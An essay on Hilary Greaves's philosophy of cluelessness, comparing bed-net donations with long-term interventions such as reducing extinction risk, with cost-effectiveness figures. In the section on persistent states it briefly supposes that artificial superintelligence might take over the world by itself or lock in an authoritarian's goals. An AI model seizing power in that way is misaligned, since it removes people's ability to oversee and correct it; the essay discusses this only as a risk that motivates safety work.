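# Hilary Greaves on cluelessness, longtermism and effective altruism

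## What Greaves means by cluelessness

In moral philosophy, a person is clueless when they have to choose between actions and cannot tell which would have the better consequences overall. According to *Hilary Greaves' home page*, Greaves is a professor of philosophy at the University of Oxford and directed the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre there, from its founding in 2017 until 2022. The institute closed in July 2025. Much of her work on cluelessness concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members ask donors to give a significant share of their money or time and to put it where each dollar or hour does the most good.

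Greaves's argument uses several technical terms. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. Some philosophers think that thin or conflicting evidence does not support any single number. On their view, a person can have imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. This set is called the person's representor, and its functions might assign rain every probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions today, the best options are those near-best for the far future.

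### Trivial acts and the far future

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in its best-known form in 2000, as an objection to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge whether an act is right only by how good its consequences are. His example, which Derek Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, is set in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her eventually leads to Hitler's crimes against millions of people.

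Angie's case is common. Shiller explains that lines of descent double with each generation back, so roughly 2 to the power of 100 of them connect Hitler to Angie's contemporaries. That number vastly exceeds the number of people then alive, so most of those who have any twentieth-century descendants are ancestors of Hitler. Going forward in time, a change to a few people in one generation becomes at least twice as many changes in the next, then four times as many, then eight.

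The process can also start with something much smaller than a massacre. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, describe a customer who goes back to a café counter over a missing dollar. This holds up the queue by a few seconds, and the people in it then meet everyone else that day at slightly different times. Eventually the delay affects a couple who are about to conceive. A different sperm fertilises the egg, a different child is born, and everything that child does differently has further effects.

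MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the argument Lenman draws from this. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the consequences our acts actually have, so if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can almost never tell whether we are acting rightly. This would be true even of Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which changed who exists today as dramatically as any act in history. But we do know that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism must be false.

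### Actual outcomes and expected value

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves thinks the worry reaches well beyond consequentialists, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to the goodness of consequences. For simplicity, she assumes determinism, so that one definite future would follow each act. Even that is open to dispute. Alan Hajek argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that talk of an act's best long-run consequences either makes no sense or rests on a startling assumption about what would have happened otherwise. In practice, we compare acts by their foreseeable effects. This is justified only if the unforeseeable effects would not reverse the verdict, and Greaves examines two reasons to think they would not.

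One suggestion is that an action's effects die away, like ripples on a pond. G. E. Moore proposed this cautiously in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart endorsed it in 1973. Greaves answers with the example of pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, which shifts the days of countless others by seconds and so changes who is conceived. The difference in value between one child's whole life and that of the child who would otherwise have existed is far larger than the value of helping someone across the road, and the number of people replaced grows with each generation.

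Shiller has since defended a version of the ripples idea. If genuinely chancy events are everywhere, history works like shuffling a deck, where placing the three of diamonds on top beforehand makes no difference to which card comes up afterwards. Richard's mercy may have made Hitler's birth more likely without much changing the probability that somebody just like him would be born. Greaves says in a footnote that giving up determinism would complicate her discussion without changing anything relevant. If Shiller is right, she seems to dismiss the issue too quickly, but the correction would do her position little harm. It would give another reason not to worry about trivial acts. Shiller's argument also seems unlikely to extend to acts that push the future in a particular direction, because it requires the futures an act leaves open to resemble a random sample of all those open before.

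The other reason is that the good and bad remote effects, even if large, might cancel out over a long enough time. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue against this. If each unforeseen effect adds either +1 or −1 to the value of the world, with equal probability and independently of the rest, the total after *n* effects is zero on average. But its average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, from about 8 after 100 effects to 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. The total is what matters morally, though cancellation probably seems plausible because the average per effect does shrink towards zero.

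Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 10 units and that a million such effects follow. The chance that helping turns out better overall is then about 50.4 per cent. The model is crude, since real effects differ in size and depend on one another, but these complications would not reliably bring the total back to zero. Greaves accepts the result and concludes that, for any pair of acts, we can never justifiably have a credence much above 50 per cent that one of them will turn out better.

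She does not think this should trouble anyone, because we can guide our choices by expected value. Take two unforeseeable outcomes, E1 and E2. It may be that helping the old lady would lead to E1 and walking past would lead to E2, or it may be the other way round. If we have no more reason to believe the one than the other, we should have the same credence, *p*, in both. The contribution to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past is then

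*p* × (value of E1 − value of E2) + *p* × (value of E2 − value of E1) = 0.

E1 and E2 do not affect the comparison, however large they are, so the foreseeable effects settle it. Greaves counts even very improbable effects as foreseeable, so long as we have clear overall reason to think one act makes them more likely than the other does.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, on which we ought to have equal credence in each of several mutually exclusive propositions if our evidence bears equally on them. Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects the principle because in its general form it leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know only that its cover has a single colour. Your credence that the cover is red should be one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one fifth if you divide them into red, green,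 blue, yellow and any other colour.

Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only the unrestricted principle. She argues that some restricted version must be true, because otherwise we would have no grounds for a credence of one half in heads when we know nothing about a coin. We would also have no grounds for following a doctor's advice, because statistical analyses of medical trials usually start from a "flat" prior that favours no hypothesis. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restrictions, so her case depends on our recognising a good instance when we see one. In the case of the old lady, every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century has an equally plausible counterpart in which walking past her does.

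That seems right for effects that depend on when a child is conceived. A three-second delay changes which child is born, but it has no connection with whether that child will be kind or cruel. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), had already given Lenman a more modest answer, that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in practical reasoning either. Once we grant some form of it, the size of the unknown effects becomes a much weaker objection. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes include the point that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

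### Complex cluelessness

Greaves names the old lady's case, and Lenman's, simple cluelessness: ignorance of far effects where every reason to expect them from one act applies equally to the alternative. She thinks it harmless. The kind that worries her is complex cluelessness, which arises between two acts, A and B, when three conditions hold:

1. We have some reason to expect that A's unforeseeable consequences would tend systematically to be much better than B's.
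2. We have some reason to expect the opposite tendency.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

In Greaves's slides for a talk on the paper, the third condition includes an explanation: the reasons are "of quite different characters".

Her main example is a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes free insecticide-treated bed nets and which charity evaluators consistently ranked at the top when she wrote. The slides assume a cost of $3,000 for each life of a child under five saved, or about $50 for each year of healthy life. The evaluators' standard calculation counted only those averted deaths. But a child's survival also has systematic effects on other people, for example by changing the size of the population, and distributing nets may have political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for front-line health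 services, governments of poor countries may do less to provide them and citizens may do less to demand them. She thinks the combined knock-on effects are almost certain to be larger than the 60 or so years of life that the child gains, but it is unknown whether they are good or bad.

The donor cannot appeal to symmetry here. Moving my hand might set off a hurricane, but keeping it still might equally set one off through a matching chain of events. Clough's worry has no matching counterpart. To decide whether the health benefits outweigh the political damage, a donor has to weigh data on child mortality against conjectures about how voters and ministries behave, and the two bodies of evidence do not mirror each other. There are reasons on both sides, but as Greaves points out, no remotely plausible principle requires us to believe a claim to degree one half whenever the arguments about it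 are inconclusive.

Greaves uses imprecise credences to model the donor's state of mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct benefit of a gift is 60 years of healthy life and its knock-on effects are worth either 200 years more or 200 years less. If the donor gave the bad case a probability of exactly 0.5, the knock-on effects would cancel out in expectation and the gift would be worth 60 years. If the donor's representor instead includes every probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the gift's expected value ranges from 100 years at 0.4 to −20 at 0.7. Giving is then better than not giving on some members of the representor and worse on others, which is how Greaves characterises cluelessness on this model. What the donor may permissibly do depends on a further rule, and she compares three. She allows that a more orthodox answer may be correct, on which a rational donor settles on one credence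 and acts on it, but she looks further because something deeper at least appears to be going on.

Part of that appearance comes from how donors behave. Greaves observes that many people who find effective altruism attractive don't give significant amounts, because they want more confidence that their money would do good before taking so large a step. Others give much less than they otherwise would, to hedge against the chance that the sacrifice is wasted or harmful. People don't hesitate like this over helping an old lady across a road.

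### Two doubts about the distinction

In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Elaine Lok-Lam Yim argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. An old lady helped by a stranger may tell her grandchildren about it. They may grow up more charitable as a result, and charitable adults may be more sympathetic to effective altruism, whose effects Greaves herself treats as complex. Most acts that affect other people have some systematic influence of this sort, which is likely to lead to a complex effect eventually.

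The objection is a good one against Greaves's choice of example, because the story about the grandchildren has no equally plausible counterpart in which walking past an old lady inspires generosity. So at least one reason to expect distant effects from helping does not apply equally to not helping. Greaves could reply that such an influence is foreseeable in her wide sense and should be counted as a small benefit. That works for the first link in the story, more kindness, but not for the last, a slightly larger effective altruist movement, because she says we cannot tell whether its value is positive or negative. She could also reply that the influence is too faint to matter, but the benefit of a safe crossing is small too, and a minute chance of a very large effect can outweigh it.

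But Yim's argument leaves the symmetry itself intact. The effects that alarmed Lenman, changes in who gets conceived, still come in matched pairs and cancel in expected value. The grandchildren example shows that a single act can have effects of both kinds, so "simple" and "complex" describe our reasons for expecting an effect better than they describe whole acts. On that reading, the distinction still holds, but purely simple cases become rare. Yim would also need to show that the complex effects left after this cancellation are usually big enough to change the comparison, which does not follow from the likelihood of a complex link somewhere in the chain.

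Greaves had already conceded that complex cases are everywhere, which led her to doubt her own account. A government deciding whether to go to war, or whether to raise taxes for schools, has good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. So does a person choosing a degree course or a job, or deciding whether to have children or give up caffeine. The reasons conflict in the same way even if the person cares only about their own family. All these choices meet the three conditions, yet most people make them somewhat arbitrarily without being especially bothered, and we would think someone unwell if every such choice paralysed them.

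She suggests that effective altruists feel the problem more keenly because they are making an optional sacrifice whose whole point is to do the most good. That would explain the feeling, but it would not show that their evidence is any worse than a school-leaver's about degree courses. The school-leaver may also be just as clueless but used to it, in which case choosing calmly is not a sign of knowledge. Greaves leaves open whether donors who defer to their sense of arbitrariness are making the same mistake as the person who cannot choose a job, or whether the three conditions fail to capture what troubles them and the right diagnosis "lies quite elsewhere".

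## The argument that cluelessness favours long-term aims

Uneasy donors still have to decide where to give. Greaves (2020), in *Evidence, cluelessness and the long term*, a talk to a student conference on 25 October 2020, compared five ways of responding to cluelessness and tentatively favoured the last, which is to fund projects that aim deliberately at the far future. Many people draw the opposite lesson. Nobody can run a controlled trial that lasts a thousand years, so cluelessness looks like an objection to longtermism. Greaves had come to think that it counts in longtermism's favour, for reasons that go roughly like this:

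1. An effect matters just as much morally whenever it occurs.
2. The effects nobody measures contribute more to an intervention's expected value than the measured ones do.
3. For a near-term intervention, which donors choose for its measurable effects within years or decades, we may not know whether the unmeasured effects are good or bad. Distributing bed nets is an example.
4. Some long-term interventions, which donors choose for their expected effect on the far future, leave us less clueless.

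She concludes that we should favour those long-term interventions.

Greaves uses a thought experiment to show that distant effects matter as much as near ones. Suppose you knew that pressing a red button today would set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years and kill millions of people. You would have overwhelming moral reason not to press it, even though you have no connection to the victims. The example is effective against the practice, common in economics, of giving welfare less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, five million deaths in two thousand years would count for about a hundredth of one death today. At 0.01 per cent a year, they would keep about four fifths of their weight, so the example does not rule out very low rates.

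A simple cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out two kinds of effects. Knock-on effects follow from the intended effect, as when more years of schooling make a country richer a generation later. Side effects, such as the political effects that worry Clough, come about in other ways. Both kinds can continue for centuries.

### A saved life and the size of later generations

Greaves uses population size to explain why she thinks the unmeasured effects dominate. A child saved by a bed net will probably grow up and have children, which would make the next generation larger. But fertility tends to fall when child mortality falls, which might make that generation smaller. The expected change is unlikely to be exactly zero, and with luck thousands of generations are still to come.

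Suppose, with invented figures, that saving one child's life changes the expected size of every later generation by a hundredth of a person, and that 5,000 generations follow. The total change is 50 people, or 3,000 years of life, fifty times the 60 or so years the child gains. The total is this large only if the change persists. If the saved life added half a person to the next generation, and the effect halved with each generation after that, the total would never exceed one person, however long humanity lasted.

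Greaves does not argue for persistence in the talk, but she can reach the same conclusion another way, because population size may affect the risk of human extinction. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, an interview published four days before the talk, report her rough estimate of 10 to the power of 15 future people in expectation. On that figure, changing the probability of extinction by one part in 10 to the power of 15 matters about as much as one life. A saved child's effect on the risk, in either direction, could therefore be minuscule and still outweigh the 60 years. Anyone who accepts the estimate and is willing to multiply such tiny probabilities by such large numbers will find it hard to deny that the unmeasured effects dominate.

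Greaves does not know whether these effects are good or bad, because she does not know whether saving lives makes the future population larger or smaller, or which would be better. Research has made some progress on the first question. In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, Roodman (2014) reviewed the evidence and concluded that where women have about two children each, saving one child leads parents to avert roughly one birth, so the population hardly changes. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where couples appeared not to limit their fertility much, he thought a saved life averts only a third to a half of a birth, so the population grows, at least in the short term. He found that saving a life rarely averts more than one birth, which would be necessary for the population to shrink.

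Evidence on bed nets themselves is less settled. Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, compared regions of 35 African countries that received nets at different times and had different levels of malaria. They estimate that the campaigns cut the average probability of dying before age five by 11.5 per cent. The campaigns also raised fertility by about 0.7 children per woman, even though women reported wanting fewer children and used more contraception. After one to three years the effect on fertility turned negative. Some women may have had children earlier rather than had more of them, and nobody will know the lasting effect until the women studied have finished having children.

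Together, the two studies point to a small increase in population or none, a more definite finding than Greaves's summary suggests. But they do not show whether an increase would be good. That depends on how population affects economic growth, peace and extinction risk, and even a donor who knew the exact number of extra people would still need to know this. The case that we do not know the sign therefore rests mostly on her second reason.

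### Refining the analysis, or giving up

The obvious remedy is to measure more effects. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on detailed evidence, has done this, and Greaves applauds it for doing so. Its 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation included little besides deaths averted among children under five. By 2020 it also included non-fatal malaria, stillbirths, other diseases and savings on treatment. It included negative effects too, namely people's loss of immunity to malaria and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide.

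Greaves sets this response aside because it only moves the boundary between what we know and what we are clueless about. All the additions concern health effects that ordinary studies can measure, and they almost entirely leave out population size over later generations. GiveWell was aware of that subject, and its *David Roodman’s draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection* begins with readers' questions about whether nets lead to overpopulation. But if the additions raised the estimated benefit of a saved life from 60 years to 90, the change would matter a great deal in a comparison of two malaria charities and very little beside an unknown effect of 3,000 years in either direction.

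Another response is to give up on effective altruism. Greaves takes this seriously, partly because of her own history. She once gave only £10 or £20 a month because she worried about wasted aid, until a student told her about GiveWell. Its research made her confident enough to consider giving 10 per cent of her salary. If cluelessness undermines that confidence, a donor may reasonably ask why they shouldn't pay off their mortgage instead. She says nobody should be shamed for asking and she hopes giving up is the wrong answer, but in the talk she offers no argument against it.

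She comes closer to one in the interview. Koehler and colleagues raise the possibility of retreating to something smaller, such as one's own family. Greaves doubts that any such retreat would avoid cluelessness, since even choosing a degree course doesn't. This is a fair reply to someone who gives up to escape uncertainty. It works less well against someone who will make a large sacrifice only for a clear benefit to others, because that person can accept uncertainty about everything and still keep the money.

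### Making bolder estimates

The third response is to estimate everything. Greaves calls this the "uber-analysis", a model that covers all of an action's effects to the end of time, with best guesses for the direction, size and value of the change in population. She admits to "profound discomfort" with it, for two reasons.

The first is arbitrariness. Suppose her model implied that a larger population is good, and she spent 20 per cent of her salary on increasing it. She would know that she could just as well have guessed the opposite and spent the same money on reducing it.

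The other reason is that donors with different guesses would work against each other. Suppose one donor values population growth at +10 per dollar and another at −10. If each spends a dollar on their own side, the effects cancel. If both value a third project at 3 per dollar, they would produce 6 by funding it together. Greaves is right that they should talk, but they need estimates to see that the third project is better, so this is a reason to coordinate, not to stop estimating. Each donor might also treat the other's opinion as evidence and revise their own figure towards zero.

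In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) defends precise numbers against the charge of arbitrariness. He agrees with Greaves that simply assigning numbers to such obscure questions is too glib, but he does not think precision is the problem. A credence can be precise but fragile, meaning that its holder expects it to move a lot with more thought or evidence. Lewis's credence that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future is fragile in this sense. He expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thinking would change his central estimate but reduce his remaining uncertainty only a little.

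On this view, a donor who decides after a few minutes' thought that the distant effects of bed nets balance out is wrong to stop thinking so soon when so much depends on the answer. If the donor had only those few minutes, acting on the best guess would be right, because Lewis's standard is the balance of probabilities, which even weak reasons can tip.

He also thinks that the main alternative, imprecise credences, makes it too hard to learn. Suppose several studies and then a systematic review found that bed nets increase population growth. A representor could still reasonably include a probability function that gives this less than an even chance, because studies are sometimes wrong. The donor might then never be able to say that donating is better than not donating.

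Lewis's evidence that rough guesses are worth having comes from forecasting tournaments. In December 2017, knowing little about politics in the 27 countries concerned, he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, and none did. On the scoring rule he uses, zero is perfect and answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Across his forecasts he scored about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. So people can get useful information out of messy evidence, at least about the next year. It is much less clear whether they can do so for the next thousand years, because no forecast over that span has ever been scored. Lewis acknowledges this gap but argues that the difference is one of degree, since forecasters often have to go well beyond any track record.

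Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that a single number can be too arbitrary and that indeterminate beliefs are a workable alternative. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* grants the intuition but rejects the wider conclusion, because we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make the world worse. This is a good objection to the claim that we are clueless about everything, but it doesn't refute Greaves's narrower claim about bed nets.

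The philosopher Amanda Askell explains the discomfort differently. In *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she says that if our credences should be precise, the main lesson of cluelessness is that we should put far more effort into finding out what our actions do in the long run. She thinks a donor might choose an untested malaria programme over bed nets even if the programme's expected direct benefit is lower, because the results would show whether to expand it or drop it. In Greaves's version, we feel uneasy because we have to choose between two options when we want a third, which is to do more research first.

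Greaves finds this plausible but doesn't think it removes the problem. She says that on some of these questions, all the evidence she could gather in a lifetime would not be enough. Askell agrees that research would not fully solve the problem, since chance events would still have unforeseeable consequences. Lewis argues that we should be roughly indifferent to questions that prove hopeless, as we are to the effects of a few seconds' delay on who is conceived. But the reasons on each side of a question don't become symmetrical just because further study is pointless. By Lewis's own standard, a donor whose best guess still leans one way after all that work should act on it.

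Greaves's complaint about arbitrariness may also be weaker than it sounds in the talk. When Wiblin asks in the interview whether someone untroubled by arbitrary numbers can just run the calculation, she answers that a person acting alone plausibly can. Bolder estimates may still not favour bed nets, since, as she points out, someone who decided that a larger population was good would probably find a better way to increase it.

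### Ignoring the far future, or aiming at it

The fourth response is to use the best analysis that doesn't depend on wild guesses and ignore the rest. Greaves compares this to looking under a lamppost because it is too dark to see anywhere else. She finds it very tempting but thinks it is wrong. In the interview, she calls it close to wishful thinking, because people want the problem to be manageable and so conclude that it is.

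Koehler offers a better argument for ignoring far effects. Morality has to guide action, so if it is inappropriate to assign probabilities to these effects at all, perhaps they cannot be part of what we ought to consider. Greaves grants that this has some appeal but replies that it works only if we are not still clueless about some choices once we ignore the far future. Her reply seems incomplete. Koehler points out that the problem gets worse over longer timescales, and Greaves agrees that it generally does, so a shorter horizon could help without removing the problem entirely. The red button is a stronger objection, because it shows that we cannot ignore effects merely because they are distant. A defender would have to ignore only those effects whose direction we cannot estimate, and a later proposal called bracketing makes this a formal rule.

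The response Greaves likes best is to "go longtermist". If most of the value of any intervention lies in the far future, and we cannot tell whether bed nets make that future better or worse, we might do better to choose interventions for their effects on it. Her main example is reducing the risk of premature human extinction. She also mentions improving the content of political institutions that are likely to last, and suggests a fund that specialises in such projects.

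In the interview she explains why these might be easier to judge. Uncertainty usually grows with time, but longtermists look for events that lock in an outcome, after which uncertainty stops growing. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity could not recover from it. A world government without competitors might also last indefinitely, as might the values built into a very powerful AI. The most disputed step in her argument is whether we can tell which actions make these outcomes more likely.

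### A weaker claim in the same week

Greaves makes a weaker claim in the interview. Koehler suggests that cluelessness threatens strong longtermism because the case for it requires the best long-term intervention to have a much larger expected benefit than the best near-term one, and we can't establish this without knowing what the long-term benefit is. Greaves replies that the ratio is unclear, and that this should make both confident longtermists and their confident opponents less sure of their views.

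Greaves argues that the objection is weaker than it looks, because cluelessness gives near-term interventions no special advantage. Donors may know fairly well how much good bed nets do in the short term, but not how much good the nets do in total, and the total is what matters to anyone who cares about the whole future.

The first three premises are enough to support this symmetrical claim. If they are true, we learn little about an intervention's overall value from a good estimate of deaths averted per dollar, and a donor cannot choose bed nets on the ground that their total effects are known. To reach the talk's conclusion, Greaves also needs her fourth premise and a reason why being less clueless about an option should count in its favour.

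The earlier example of the donor shows why. A gift to bed nets was worth anything from −20 to 100 years of healthy life, depending on the probability function in the donor's representor. Suppose that a gift to reduce extinction risk is worth 10 years on the function where nets are worth 100, and 1,000 years on the function where nets are worth −20. The gift to reduce extinction risk is better than doing nothing on both functions, so the donor is less clueless about it. But nets are the better gift on the first function and the worse one on the second, so the donor is still clueless about which gift is better.

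Greaves could close this gap if the future is so large that reducing extinction risk beats bed nets on every function, or if some principle favours options that are more reliably good. She does not defend such a principle in the talk. When Koehler asks whether cluelessness favours more robustly good options, such as promoting world peace, Greaves calls the idea plausible but "very non-obvious".

She is tentative about the stronger conclusion. She calls longtermism "probably" her favourite response, but tells the students that she doesn't know the answer, that she struggles with the question herself, and that it needs much more research. Similarly, she says in the interview that attempts to improve average welfare in the very far future may prove too difficult, but that paying people to study them still looks worthwhile.

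## Whether long-term interventions escape the same ignorance

Greaves's fourth premise is that some long-term interventions leave donors less clueless than bed nets do. Her reason is lock-in. Once humanity is extinct, it is as easy to predict whether humans will exist in a million years as whether they will exist next year.

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill later put the idea more exactly. They define a persistent state as one that the world, once in it, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such states, one better than the other, and the world may soon settle into either. If we can change the probability that it settles into the better one, the effect will not fade quickly.

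Their main example besides extinction is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. It might take over by itself, or an authoritarian leader who got it first might dominate the world and then hand power to a system with the same goals. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Greaves gives two reasons why values could persist in this way. Value systems spread from person to person, so an early change can determine which one prevails, and an AI does not die as people do. The paper also appears as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The figures below come from the 2021 version.

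Lock-in removes less of our ignorance about long-term effects than it seems to. Extinction is permanent, but people who escape one catastrophe can still die in the next. A donor also needs to know that the gift makes the better outcome more likely rather than less likely.

### How long a difference has to last

The philosopher Christian Tarsney models the first problem in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), which compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would raise, by some small amount *p*, the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

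He deliberately sets *p* very low. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, which is about two trillionths of the work humanity will do in those thousand years. So *p* is 0.01 × 2 × 10^−12, or 2 × 10^−14.

After the first thousand years, there is a constant yearly probability, *r*, of an event that cancels the difference the research made. A later war or disease might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and fill the gap. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the difference lasts 1/*r* years on average. If humanity stays on Earth and its existence is worth *V* years of healthy life each year, the research has an expected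 value of

*p* × *V* ÷ *r*.

With *V* at 6 billion, the research matches the 10,000 years from public health when *r* is 0.000000012, or one cancelling event in about 83 million years. Thornley's outline of the paper, *Summary*, gives this threshold and two others. If humanity settles other star systems, the settled region grows roughly as the cube of time, and *r* need only be below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. The third threshold is again for an Earth-bound civilisation, but without the cautious assumptions. If the research cuts near-term risk by one in ten billion, and the civilisation is worth a hundred times as much as today's, an *r* of 0.006 is low enough, which means the difference has to last only about 170 years on average.

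It is hard to say which of these thresholds the world meets. Tarsney notes that the most pessimistic academic estimate of near-term risk, a 50 per cent chance that humanity does not survive the century, implies a yearly rate of about 0.007. Most others imply at least 0.0001. If rates like these continued for ever, the cautious Earth-bound case would fail by a factor of thousands and the case with space settlement would be close. But *r* describes the world more than a thousand years from now, when today's dangers may have passed. Uncertainty about *r* also helps the longtermist, because the longer a civilisation survives, the more likely that the rate was low all along.

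A small credence in an enormous future can decide the comparison too. In an example from Thornley, the donor has a credence of one in a thousand that space will be settled. Given settlement, the donor has a credence of one in a thousand that *r* is very low, and one in a million that stars each support 10^25 lives at a time. The research then comes out more than a hundred billion times better than public health, though this won't reassure anyone who distrusts bets on tiny probabilities.

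So the need for persistence does not defeat long-term interventions, at least for people who maximise expected value. For a clueless donor, though, the important quantity is *p*, a difference between two probabilities. Tarsney points out that *p* can be negative, but he assumes that nobody would consider the research without judging *p* to be positive. A clueless donor may be unable to make that judgement.

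### Lives per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill do the corresponding calculation for AI. They assume that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and leave out the nets' long-run effects. The benefit of work on AI safety depends on how many people the future will contain, how likely an AI catastrophe is, and what share of that risk $1 billion would remove. Because $1 billion is ten million lots of $100,

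lives per $100 = future people × risk × share removed ÷ 10,000,000.

They think even a highly conservative estimate would put the risk at 0.1 per cent over the century and the share of that risk removed at 1 per cent. With 10^14 future people, the lowest of their three population estimates, $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives.

They answer the obvious objection that these inputs are arbitrary by working out what someone would have to believe for bed nets to be the better choice. Their example, in the first row below, assumes 10^14 future people, a risk of 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion of spending that removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. The other rows change one or two inputs at a time. The figures show how the result depends on the inputs and are not estimates of the risk today.

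| Future people | Risk of AI catastrophe | Share of the risk removed by $1 billion | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 10^15 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| 10^14 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 10^14 | 0.001% | 1% | 1 |
| 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 10^14 | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |

Bed nets come out 25 times better than the first row. The two would be equal if any one input in that row were 25 times larger, or if two inputs were each five times larger. Greaves and MacAskill call the beliefs in the first row unreasonable, but they admit that the issue is contentious and want more research on the numbers.

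They give a similar answer to people who think credences here should be imprecise. On that view, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value on every function in the representor, so a single function like the one in the first row would stop AI safety from being clearly better than bed nets. They do not think any reasonable representor contains such a function. But they are right to concede that this is less clear than their claim about precise credences, because to exclude a function from the representor, they must show that it is unreasonable even as one possibility among many.

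Their other examples suggest that the projects with the best evidence have the smallest expected benefits. For about $1.2 billion, astronomers could find nearly all the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. With 10^14 future people, their lowest population estimate, this would save 0.00003 lives per $100, and strengthening health systems against pandemics would save about 0.02, compared with 0.025 for bed nets. With 10^18 future people, both would save far more than bed nets. On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does better than bed nets. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI safety, and they rely on surveys of experts and their own judgement.

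### When a project might backfire

Every result in the table is positive because all three inputs are. But suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by a relative 1 per cent and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On the inputs in the last row, the expected benefit then falls from 100 lives per $100 to 2, which is still 80 times better than bed nets. If the chances are reversed, each $100 causes an expected loss of two lives. A donor whose representor includes both sets of probabilities cannot tell whether the gift is better than burning the money. Assuming a larger future doesn't help, because it increases the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same factor.

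Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to have the opposite effect. That seems reasonable about the intended effect. But bed nets are also more likely to prevent malaria than to cause it, and Greaves was worried about their other effects.

The two cases still differ in the size of the intended effect. A bed net is meant to add 60 or so years of life, which even a small change in later generations can outweigh. The intended effect of preventing extinction is as large as any side effect is likely to be, so it can matter that an intervention is even modestly more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. This is probably the best reason to accept Greaves's fourth premise. But side effects can also change the probability of extinction, and once they are counted, the intervention may no longer seem more likely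 to lower the risk.

The effects of long-term interventions are harder to check. A malaria charity can count deaths and stop if the nets don't work. Nobody can rerun the century without a particular AI policy to see whether it helped, so a harmful project could attract money for decades. Donors can at least check the intermediate steps. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Physics explains how tracking asteroids helps humanity survive. For political institutions or AI policy, the link between intermediate results and survival is disputed, so the objection is much stronger there.

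Good intentions may also be a weaker guide to outcomes than they appear. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept MacAskill's point that people sometimes benefit others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. But they argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad. Their argument makes it riskier to assume that the unmeasured effects of a well-meant project cancel out, though it does not favour bed nets, which have accidental effects too.

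### Whether the future is good on balance

The calculation also assumes that future lives are good on average. On the lowest population estimate, this has to be true over about a million years. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we may have no idea whether future lives will be good on average, particularly if we count the suffering of beings other than humans. The strong form of this view is that we are entirely ignorant of whether the distant future is good or bad, while the weak form is that we are ignorant enough that our calculations should account for this ignorance.

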